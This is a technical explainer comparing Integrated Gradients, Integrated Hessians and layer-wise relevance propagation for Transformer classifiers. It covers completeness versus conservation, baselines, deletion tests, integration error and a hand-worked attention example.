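# Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians and layer-wise relevance propagation for Transformer classifiers: completeness, conservation and cost

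## What attribution methods measure, and what completeness and conservation require

An attribution method takes a single prediction of a neural network and gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The parts are usually words or pieces of words in a text, and pixels or small squares in an image. Positive numbers mark evidence for the predicted class and negative numbers evidence against it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a reference input $x'$ called the baseline. The attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$.

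That definition doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, and three families of methods define it differently for Transformers. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages first derivatives of the output along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Integrated Hessians (IH) averages second derivatives and so scores pairs of inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Supporters of IG and IH usually appeal to completeness, a rule about what the attributions add up to, while supporters of LRP appeal to conservation. The two properties coincide in some simple networks but generally not in Transformers.

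### Inside a Transformer classifier

A Transformer works on lists of numbers, so its input must be converted first. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into tokens (words or word pieces), and a lookup table maps each token to an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, commonly 196 of them, and a linear layer turns each patch into an embedding. The network then adds information about position. Because derivatives can be taken with respect to a word's embedding but not the word itself, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the position-encoded embeddings as the input features when checking whether attributions add up.

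The embeddings pass through a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In attention, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. In the notation of Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, the computation is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a matching score. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum, which makes them positive weights that add to one, and the output for each token is the weighted average of the values. Several such attention heads run side by side. A token therefore influences the result by two routes: through its value, and through the weights, which themselves depend on the tokens. Most of the difficulty in attributing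 a Transformer's output comes from this multiplication of one input-dependent quantity by another.

The feed-forward part treats each token separately. It applies a linear layer $z = Wx + b$, then a nonlinearity, then another linear layer. The simplest nonlinearity is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$; BERT uses GELU, a smooth relative of it. Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a workable range. The core of the common variant LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation,

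$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}},$$

so every output depends on every number in the vector. Residual connections add the input of each part back to its output. At the top, a classification layer produces one score per class, the logit, and a last softmax can turn the logits into probabilities.

Attributions that add up to a probability are on a different scale from those that add up to a logit, so it matters which one an attribution explains. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ with values between 0 and 1 and attribute the probability in their image examples, whereas Achtibat and colleagues leave out the final softmax for nearly every method they compare.

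### Gradients, Hessians and the simplest attribution

The gradient of the score is a list of partial derivatives, one for each input number. Each is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes and the others stay fixed. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th partial derivative changes as input $j$ changes. For $F = x_1 x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$ and the off-diagonal Hessian entries are 1, because the effect of $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_2$. For $F = x_1 + x_2$, those entries are zero. Second derivatives are therefore well suited to finding interactions, the part of an output that depends on two features jointly.

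Second derivatives also take a lot of computation. A 100-token text in BERT has 76,800 input numbers. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, but the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, would have about 5.9 billion entries. Programs therefore compute the product of the Hessian and one chosen vector, called a Hessian-vector product, without building the full matrix.

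Gradient × Input is the cheapest attribution one can make from a gradient:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain multiplying the gradient by the input with a linear model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, are what they call local attributions, which describe the effect of investing one more unit of money. If the investor put 10,000 into $x_1$ and 100 into $x_2$, the two investments contribute 10,500 and 1,000 to the final capital, so $x_1$ now ranks above $x_2$. They call these contributions global attributions, which describe the effect of a feature compared with its absence.

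For a linear model without a constant term Gradient × Input gets this exactly right. For a curved function it can fail completely, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with one variable and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

With the baseline $x' = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output rises from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(2) = 1$. Only $x$ changed, so $x$ must be responsible for the rise. But the function rises only between 0 and 1 and is flat beyond that, so its derivative at 2 is zero and Gradient × Input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. IG instead averages the derivative over the whole line from 0 to 2, which gives ½, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to recover the full change of 1.

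The failure can also occur in smooth functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$, the function has risen by 0.993 from its value at zero, but its derivative has fallen to 0.034, a pattern researchers call saturation.

### The axioms

The true attributions are not known, so Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging methods by properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Here $A_i(F)$ denotes the attribution of feature $i$ at input $x$ with baseline $x'$.

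- Sensitivity (a): if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(F) \neq 0$.
- Sensitivity (b): if $F$ does not depend on $x_i$ at all, then $A_i(F) = 0$.
- Implementation invariance: if $F(x) = G(x)$ for every $x$, then $A_i(F) = A_i(G)$ for every $i$, however differently the two networks are built.
- Linearity: $A_i(aF + bG) = a\,A_i(F) + b\,A_i(G)$.
- Symmetry: if swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$.
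- Completeness: $\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$.

Gradient × Input breaks sensitivity (a) and completeness in the ReLU example above. IG satisfies all six. Sundararajan and colleagues also cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing: the only methods with implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness are path methods, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to input. Among single routes, only the straight line always respects symmetry. (Averages over several routes can satisfy the axioms too, and the Shapley value from game theory is one such average.)

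The theorem does not specify a baseline, so it supports IG less strongly than it may appear to. Sarpong and Commey work through $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG attributes ½ to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results satisfy every axiom, but they compare the input with different baselines.

### Relevance propagation and the bias problem

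LRP does not come from gradients along a path. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a bookkeeping constraint. The relevance at the output equals the score $f(x)$, and each layer must hand the same total to the layer below:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

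This is conservation. It fixes the totals and leaves the division open, so LRP needs a propagation rule for every kind of layer. For a linear layer the standard choice is the ε-rule,

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias, a learned constant. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Relevance passes unchanged through a nonlinearity with one input and one output, such as ReLU, but attention and normalisation need their own rules.

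Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone guarantees very little. Their counterexample divides $f(x)$ among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The shares sum to $f(x)$, but every input gets the same sign as the prediction, including inputs whose contributions had the opposite sign.

Nor does the ε-rule conserve relevance exactly. When $z_j$ is positive, the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive

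$$R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right).$$

With weighted inputs of 3 and 1 and a bias of 1, for example, a fifth of the neuron's relevance goes to the bias. With a negative bias, the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had. Papers differ on whether the bias's share counts as conserved. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues follow Bach and colleagues in treating the bias as an extra neuron and regard its share as preserved. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) also treats the bias as a neuron but describes the relevance as trapped there, since a bias neuron has no inputs to pass it to. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) holds that exact conservation requires both a network without bias contributions and propagation rules that lose no relevance.

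The choice has consequences for the other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \quad G = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

They differ only in where the bias of −1 sits. At the input $(3, 1)$ both output 1. A calculation by hand, with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, gives these attributions for $(x_1, x_2)$:

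| Method | Network $F$ | Network $G$ | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| ε-rule, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |

With the bias in the denominator, LRP gives the two networks the same attributions, but the input relevances add up to 2 when the score is 1, because the bias receives the remaining −1. If the bias is left out, the input relevances add up to the score, but LRP is no longer implementation-invariant. This probably explains why Sundararajan and colleagues reject LRP for violating implementation invariance, while Sarpong and Commey list it as implementation-invariant under its standard rules.

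The agreement in the top row is expected, because Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input when ReLU is the only nonlinearity, and gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Their proof excludes units that multiply two inputs together, as attention does. For other nonlinearities, the ε-rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of the nonlinearity's output to its input. For the sigmoid, this ratio grows without bound as the input approaches zero, and they found that attributions became concentrated on a few features. For GELU, the ratio stays between 0 and 1, which avoids that problem in Transformers, but the ε-rule is no longer exactly equivalent to Gradient × Input.

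### Two different sums

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the scores of the input and the baseline, $F(x) - F(x')$, while conservation requires them to sum to the input's score, $F(x)$. Suppose a review has a logit of 4.0 and the baseline, an all-zero embedding, has a logit of 1.5. A complete attribution distributes 2.5 among the tokens, and a conserving one distributes 4.0. The two totals are equal only if the baseline's score is zero. A ReLU network without biases always scores zero on the zero input, but a Transformer with biases may not, which is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the baseline scores close to zero.

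Completeness also differs from conservation in that it is a single equation, relating the input attributions to the network's output. If a numerical IG result violates it, the usual cause is too few steps in the average, and the error gives no information about any particular layer. Conservation applies at every layer, so one can add up the relevance after each component and find where the total goes wrong. Path methods also allow some checks within the network. Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, an extension of IG whose scores for the neurons in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

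Many papers do not distinguish completeness from conservation. Ali and colleagues use conservation, completeness and efficiency as names for one axiom, under which the input scores sum to the network's output, and call the layer-by-layer version a particularly strong form of it. Sarpong and Commey derive completeness from conservation, which is correct if the baseline score is zero. Papers also disagree about whether LRP has a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as using one, while Bach and colleagues stress that it requires no second point besides the input. Both descriptions are partly right, because the user supplies no baseline, but the ε-rule measures each contribution as $x_i w_{ij}$, which is a comparison with $x_i = 0$. Ancona and colleagues show that the ε-rule matches DeepLIFT, a method with an explicit reference input, when that reference is zero, the network has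 no biases and its nonlinearities pass through the origin.

### What receives a score

A score can belong to one embedding dimension, a token, an image patch, an internal neuron or a pair of inputs. Gradient methods on text first produce one score per embedding dimension. Since few people can use 768 scores per word, these are usually added up. Ali and colleagues define a token's relevance this way, as the dot product of its embedding and the gradient. Adding the scores preserves their total, but taking absolute values or a vector length first does not, so the resulting heatmap no longer satisfies completeness even if the underlying method did.

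LRP also produces scores for internal neurons, because it passes relevance through them from the output to the input. Measuring interactions between features requires scores for pairs. With a zero baseline and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, IG gives each feature ½ for both $x_1 x_2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Only a score for the pair distinguishes the two functions. IH produces a matrix of these scores, whose entries also sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

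### Deletion tests

An attribution can satisfy an axiom and still be a poor guide to the model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, meaning how well the attributions predict what happens to the output when features disappear. The standard experiment ranks the features by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with something neutral and records how far the score falls. For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write the fall as

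$$f(x)_{\hat y} - f(\mathrm{Replace}(x, e))_{\hat y},$$

where $\hat y$ is the class the model originally predicted and $e$ marks the tokens to keep. If the experimenter removes the top tokens, the quantity is called comprehensiveness, and a large fall is good. If the experimenter keeps only the top tokens, it is called sufficiency, and a small fall is good. Hase and colleagues average over several proportions between 5% and 50%.

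Image studies often run deletion in both orders, most important first and least important first. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches of an image to zero one by one in each order and takes the difference between the areas under the two curves. On the ImageNet photographs, the difference is 0.514 − 0.174 = 0.340 for an LRP method and 0.269 for attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers.

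Interactions limit what any such test can show about single features. In $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, deleting either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. The two drops add up to 2, but a complete attribution must sum to 1, so it cannot predict both.

The more serious weakness is that the altered inputs may resemble nothing in the training data. A photograph with blacked-out patches, or a sentence full of mask tokens, may lower the score merely because it is unusual. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as their reason for turning to axioms. Hase and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a BERT model learns to classify the sentiment of single words from training that never includes the mask token. If the word is then replaced with a mask, the comparison rests entirely on the model's output for an input it never learned to classify, and that output depends largely on arbitrary factors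 such as the random starting weights.

One repair, ROAR, deletes the features from the training data as well and retrains the model. This removes the mismatch but tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that the shape of the deleted region can also leak information about the class. Hase and colleagues instead add copies of each text with parts removed at random during the original training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness, so under that definition deletion tests on ordinary Transformers do not measure faithfulness. That seems too strict for comparing methods on existing models, but it does mean that scores are comparable only when the model, the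 replacement value and the proportion removed are the same.

Even then a high score can mislead. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised attributions directly for the insertion test, which reverses deletion by adding the top-ranked pixels to an empty image. Their maps got the best scores of any method on convolutional image networks. When the researchers switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, the maps kept roughly 80% of their insertion score. The added pixels were therefore producing the right answer largely through channels the network had not relied on for the intact image. Tests on a Vision Transformer showed the same failure.

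## One attention step calculated by hand with each method

A single attention step is small enough to work through by hand, and it already contains the product of weight and value that makes Transformers hard to attribute. Suppose that a query attends to two positions. The first has an attention score of 0 and a value of 0. The second has an attention score $a = \ln 3 \approx 1.0986$ and a value $v = 4$. The softmax gives the second position the weight

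$$s(a) = \frac{e^a}{e^0 + e^a} = \frac{3}{1 + 3} = 0.75,$$

and the first position the remaining 0.25. The output is $0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 4 = 3$. The first position adds nothing, which leaves a function of two features, $f(a, v) = s(a)\,v$.

Both features have a baseline of zero, where the output is $\tfrac12 \times 0 = 0$, so completeness and conservation require the same total, 3. Setting $a$ to zero gives the two positions equal weights of ½ but does not remove the second, which would require a score of minus infinity.

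Four outputs of the function help in judging the attributions: $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(a,0) = 0$, $f(0,v) = 2$ and $f(a,v) = 3$. Raising the value alone adds 2, raising the attention score alone adds nothing, and the remaining 1 appears only when both are raised. Much of the difference between the methods' results comes from how they attribute that remaining 1.

### Gradients at the input and along a path

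The derivative of the softmax weight is $s(1-s) = 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The two partial derivatives are therefore $\partial f/\partial v = s = 0.75$ and $\partial f/\partial a = v\,s(1-s) = 4 \times 0.1875 = 0.75$, which happen to be equal. Gradient × Input multiplies each by its feature:

$$R_v = 4 \times 0.75 = 3.000, \qquad R_a = 1.0986 \times 0.75 = 0.824.$$

The sum is 3.824, which is 0.824 too large. With the weight fixed, the output is proportional to $v$, so $v$ already receives all of it, and the share for $a$ is added to that. The surplus equals the covariance between attention scores and values under the attention weights, which is the weighted mean of their product (3.296) minus the product of their weighted means (2.472). Ali and colleagues show that a covariance of this kind breaks conservation in attention heads.

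IG scales both features together, from $(0,0)$ to $(a,v)$, and averages the derivatives on the way. At the fraction $t$ of the path the weight is $s(ta)$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_v = v \int_0^1 s(ta)\,dt = \frac{v}{a}\Big[\ln(1 + e^{ta})\Big]_0^1 = 4\,\frac{\ln 4 - \ln 2}{\ln 3} = 2.524,$$

$$\mathrm{IG}_a = a \int_0^1 tv\,s(ta)\big(1 - s(ta)\big)\,dt = v\,s(a) - \mathrm{IG}_v = 0.476.$$

The second line uses integration by parts. The sum is exactly 3. The attention weight rises from ½ to 0.75 along the path and averages 0.631, and $v$ receives four times that average. The attention score receives less than under Gradient × Input mainly because the value is small early in the path, so changing the weight there has little effect.

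If the baseline keeps $v$ at 4 and sets only $a$ to zero, the baseline output is 2, and IG attributes the remaining 1 entirely to $a$. This baseline would be better for measuring only what the unequal attention added.

### Numerical error in Integrated Gradients

For a real network nobody has a formula for the integral, so programs average the gradient at a limited number of points. The sum of the attributions is then an average of the derivative along the path,

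$$h(t) = v\,s(ta) + ta\,v\,s(ta)\big(1 - s(ta)\big),$$

which rises from $h(0) = 2$ through $h(\tfrac12) = 3.046$ to $h(1) = 3.824$. The sum formula that Sundararajan and colleagues give uses the right-hand end of each step. With a single step, that end is the input itself, and IG turns into Gradient × Input. With two steps it averages 3.046 and 3.824, which gives 3.435. A single step evaluated at its midpoint gives 3.046.

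| Rule | Gradient evaluations | $v$ | $a$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoint, 1 step | 1 | 3.000 | 0.824 | 3.824 |
| Right endpoint, 2 steps | 2 | 2.768 | 0.667 | 3.435 |
| Midpoint, 1 step | 1 | 2.536 | 0.510 | 3.046 |
| Midpoint, 2 steps | 2 | 2.527 | 0.484 | 3.011 |
| Trapezoidal rule, 1 step | 2 | 2.500 | 0.412 | 2.912 |
| Gauss–Legendre, 2 points | 2 | 2.524 | 0.476 | 2.999 |
| Exact integral | – | 2.524 | 0.476 | 3.000 |

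The right-endpoint rule overshoots because $h$ rises along the whole path. Its error is about $0.91/m$ for $m$ steps, so it needs 31 steps to come within 1% of the correct total, while the midpoint rule needs two. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 steps for IG in their comparison of methods, but here 20 right-endpoint steps are only about as accurate as one midpoint step. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) explains that the midpoint rule is second-order accurate on sufficiently smooth functions, so doubling the steps cuts the error to about a quarter, and that it needs no more gradient evaluations than an endpoint rule.

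The advantage is less certain on networks with kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compared sampled IG with the exact integral on piecewise-linear image networks. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the two ends of each step, needed far fewer samples than left or right endpoints to come within 5% of the exact integral, but it did worse on some images for every model.

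Gauss–Legendre integration chooses both the points and their weights so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for graph data built entirely from polynomial operations, so that a known number of points gives IG without integration error. Softmax isn't a polynomial, so this attention step has no such guarantee, but two points leave an error of only 0.001.

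Real networks usually need many more points than this example. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5% in most of their applications, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *XU-RS* (2026) computed IG on a language model with 512 points for 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. The error in a single feature can also be larger than the error in the total. In this example, one midpoint step gets the total right to within 1.5% but overstates the share of $a$ by 7%.

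### Two ways of propagating relevance

In LRP, the output starts with a relevance of 3. The CP-LRP rule of Ali and colleagues treats the attention weights as constants, which turns the step into an ordinary linear layer with weights 0.25 and 0.75. The contributions of the two positions are 0 and 3, so the second value receives

$$R_v = \frac{0.75 \times 4}{3} \times 3 = 3,$$

and $a$ receives 0. The total is right. The attention score still affects the answer, since $v$ would receive only 2 if $a$ were zero, but none of the credit goes to it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a newer method for Vision Transformers, DAVE, that also holds the attention weights fixed. Achtibat and colleagues object that such rules leave the queries and keys without any relevance at all.

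Their own method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the rules for one attention step, and with these numbers they give

$$R_v = R_s = \frac{0.75 \times 4}{2 \times 3} \times 3 = 1.5,$$

where $R_s$ is the relevance of the second position's weight. The first position's weight multiplies a value of zero and receives nothing. The softmax rule then passes relevance from the weights to the attention scores:

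$$R_a = a\,\Big(R_s - s(a) \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big) = 1.0986 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.5) = 0.412.$$

The two features together receive 1.912, exactly half of the Gradient × Input total, because AttnLRP halves the product and then uses the same softmax derivative.

The other 1.088 goes to a bias term inside the softmax rule. The rule approximates the softmax by a straight line through the actual input, $s \approx 0.1875\,a + 0.544$, and the constant 0.544 belongs to no feature. Of this constant, 0.5 is the weight the position would have at a score of zero, and the remaining 0.044 is the error from extending the line back to zero. In units of relevance, the default weight receives 1.000 and the approximation error 0.088. Achtibat et al. defend the bias term by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ even when every score is zero. You et al. also regard that uniform output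 as default behaviour rather than evidence from the input, but they consider the softmax rule a probable source of error.

Dividing the 1.088 equally between the two attention scores would restore the total but make LRP numerically unstable. The first score is zero and would receive 0.544. In the layer below, LRP would divide this relevance by the score's value, which is zero except for the small stabiliser $\varepsilon$, so the result would be extremely large. Achtibat and colleagues give this instability as their reason for keeping the bias term.

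A full network can lose more relevance than this single step. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vision Transformers keep 0.29 of the total relevance with AttnLRP's softmax rule and 0.82 with frozen attention weights, compared with 0.64 and 1 in the single step. *HiLRP* concludes that AttnLRP's result is not a decomposition of the output, whereas Achtibat and colleagues count relevance in a bias term as preserved. The arithmetic is the same under both views, and a heatmap shows only the relevance that reached the inputs.

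### Separating the interaction

The results so far don't show that $a$ and $v$ interact. The additive function $0.631\,v + 0.434\,a$, for example, has the same IG attributions at this input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) distinguishes such cases with IH, which applies IG to each IG attribution in turn.

The attribution of $v$, as a function of both features, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_v(a, v) = v\,G(a), \qquad G(a) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^a) - \ln 2}{a}.$$

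Applying IG to this function with respect to $v$ gives the main effect of $v$, the part of its attribution that remains after taking out interactions:

$$\Gamma_{vv} = v \int_0^1 G(ta)\,dt = 4 \times 0.5670 = 2.268.$$

This integral has to be evaluated numerically. The rest follows from completeness, because each row of the IH matrix sums to the IG attribution of its feature:

$$\Gamma_{va} = 2.5237 - 2.2681 = 0.2556, \qquad \Gamma_{aa} = 0.4763 - 0.2556 = 0.2207.$$

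The matrix is symmetric, so the interaction appears twice, as $\Gamma_{va}$ and $\Gamma_{av}$. The total is $2.268 + 0.221 + 2 \times 0.256$, which is 3 apart from rounding error. For the additive function, the interaction would be zero.

The term "main effect" can mislead here. When $v$ is at its baseline of zero, the output is zero whatever the attention score, so $a$ has no effect of its own, yet IH gives it a main effect of 0.221. The joint part calculated from the four outputs at the beginning is 1, but the two interaction entries sum to only 0.511. IH averages along a path on which both features rise together, so some of their joint effect ends up in the main effects. The product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ is a clearer example, because all four entries of its IH matrix are ¼ although neither feature has any effect without the other. A nonzero IH interaction therefore shows that two features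 act jointly, but its size is not the amount of output that would be lost without their joint effect.

IH is also more sensitive to coarse integration, because it averages over two path variables. Janizek and colleagues' grid formula uses right endpoints for both. It gives an interaction of 0.824 with one point and 0.528 with a two-by-two grid, compared with the exact value of 0.256. A single point at the midpoint of both variables gives 0.270. Janizek and colleagues report that completeness generally holds approximately with fewer than 300 samples, and that around 50 are often enough.

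### The results side by side

| Method | Value $v$ | Attention score $a$ | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 3.000 | 0.824 | – | 3.824 |
| IG | 2.524 | 0.476 | – | 3.000 |
| LRP, frozen attention weights | 3.000 | 0 | – | 3.000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.500 | 0.412 | – | 1.912 (bias term: 1.088) |
| IH | 2.268 | 0.221 | 2 × 0.256 | 3.000 |

Every method except LRP with frozen weights assigns a nonzero attribution to the attention score that directs attention to the second position. The feature attributions sum to the total of 3 under IG, IH and LRP with frozen weights, but under AttnLRP they do so only if the bias term is included. Only IH shows that the attention score and the value act jointly.

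The example shows how the definitions differ, but not which method is best, because the ranking depends on the standard used to judge them. You et al. use leave-one-out as their reference, which sets one feature to its baseline and records the drop in the output. Here the drops are 3 for $v$ and 1 for $a$. Gradient × Input comes closest to these values, even though its attributions don't add up to the total change in output. As with the plain product $x_1 x_2$, no complete attribution could match both drops, because their sum, 4, differs from that total change.

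Every method ranks $v$ above $a$, so a deletion test that used only the ranking of the features would give the same result for all of them. With hundreds of tokens and many layers, differences in how the methods divide credit can also change the ranking, and the test results can then differ.

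## Integrated Gradients on a text classifier

The attention step had only two inputs. A BERT sentiment classifier has tens of thousands, and its baseline has to represent the absence of words, which is harder to define than an attention score of zero. The method itself stays the same. For token $i$ and embedding dimension $j$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij},$$

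where $x$ holds the embeddings of the review, $x'$ those of the baseline, and $R_i$ is the score that a reader sees on the token.

### From a sentence to token scores

The user first chooses $F$. A two-class sentiment model has a positive and a negative logit, and the final softmax depends only on their difference. If a word raises both logits by the same amount, it receives a positive attribution for the positive logit even though it doesn't change the prediction. Attributing the difference between the logits avoids this. The difference is also 0 for a neutral input. If the user attributes the probability instead, a neutral input has a value of ½, so the attributions sum to only about ½ even for a very confident prediction.

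The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text. They concede that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of zero length represents the least important word possible. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, use the padding token, which extends short texts to a common length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding embedding is untrained and might lie close to a word with a definite meaning. Enguehard prefers the mask token, because BERT's pretraining substituted it for random words, which should have left it about equally close to all of them. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, tried five special tokens as baselines and got the best results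 for IG with the unknown-word token, although IG did well with all five.

BERT also adds a classification marker at the start of each text and a separator at the end. If the baseline replaces these, they receive part of the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the baseline for their translation experiment. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, used a zero baseline and found that IG put too much weight on the classification marker, which left less for the words.

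The program then evaluates the gradient at $m$ points between the two sets of embeddings, with one forward and one backward pass for each. It averages the gradients, multiplies the average by $x - x'$ and adds up the 768 products for each token. All words move together, so at the halfway point every word is halfway to the baseline.

Finally, one checks the completeness residual,

$$r = \sum_i R_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

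For BERT on SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews, Enguehard measured a residual of 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250. Five times as many steps cut the residual to a little under a fifth, about as expected from an endpoint rule. Mariotti and colleagues added steps until the residual fell below 1% of the change in output, a stricter limit than the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues allow. Such percentages are of little use when the review and the baseline have nearly the same score, because the change in output is then close to zero.

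A smaller residual doesn't necessarily make the scores more useful. In Enguehard's test, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250 raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352 and made sufficiency very slightly worse. The word ranking had evidently stabilized long before the sum was accurate.

### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at the fraction $\alpha$ of the path, so that $\varphi(0) = F(x')$ and $\varphi(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

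$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the IG attributions on the right.

The derivatives have to exist almost everywhere along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the counterexample $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is not differentiable where its two inputs are equal. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on those points, so IG is undefined. BERT's GELU, softmax and LayerNorm are smooth, so the problem doesn't arise there.

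The proof works for any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$, not just the straight one. All such paths give attributions with the same sum, so completeness is no reason to prefer IG to other path methods.

### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight-line path because it preserves symmetry. For the function $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$, because the product stays at zero while $x_1$ rises, and 1 to $x_2$. This breaks symmetry because the two features play identical roles. Their proof generalises the example by showing that wherever a path lets two features take different values, one can construct a similar symmetric function on that stretch for which the path gives the two features unequal attributions.

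Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later papers contain counterexamples to this argument and to the claim that only path methods satisfy the four axioms of the cost-sharing theorem.

Symmetry does not single out the straight-line path because it only applies when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and any other path in all others. In a sentence, such matches occur mainly between repeated words, so symmetry alone barely constrains the path.

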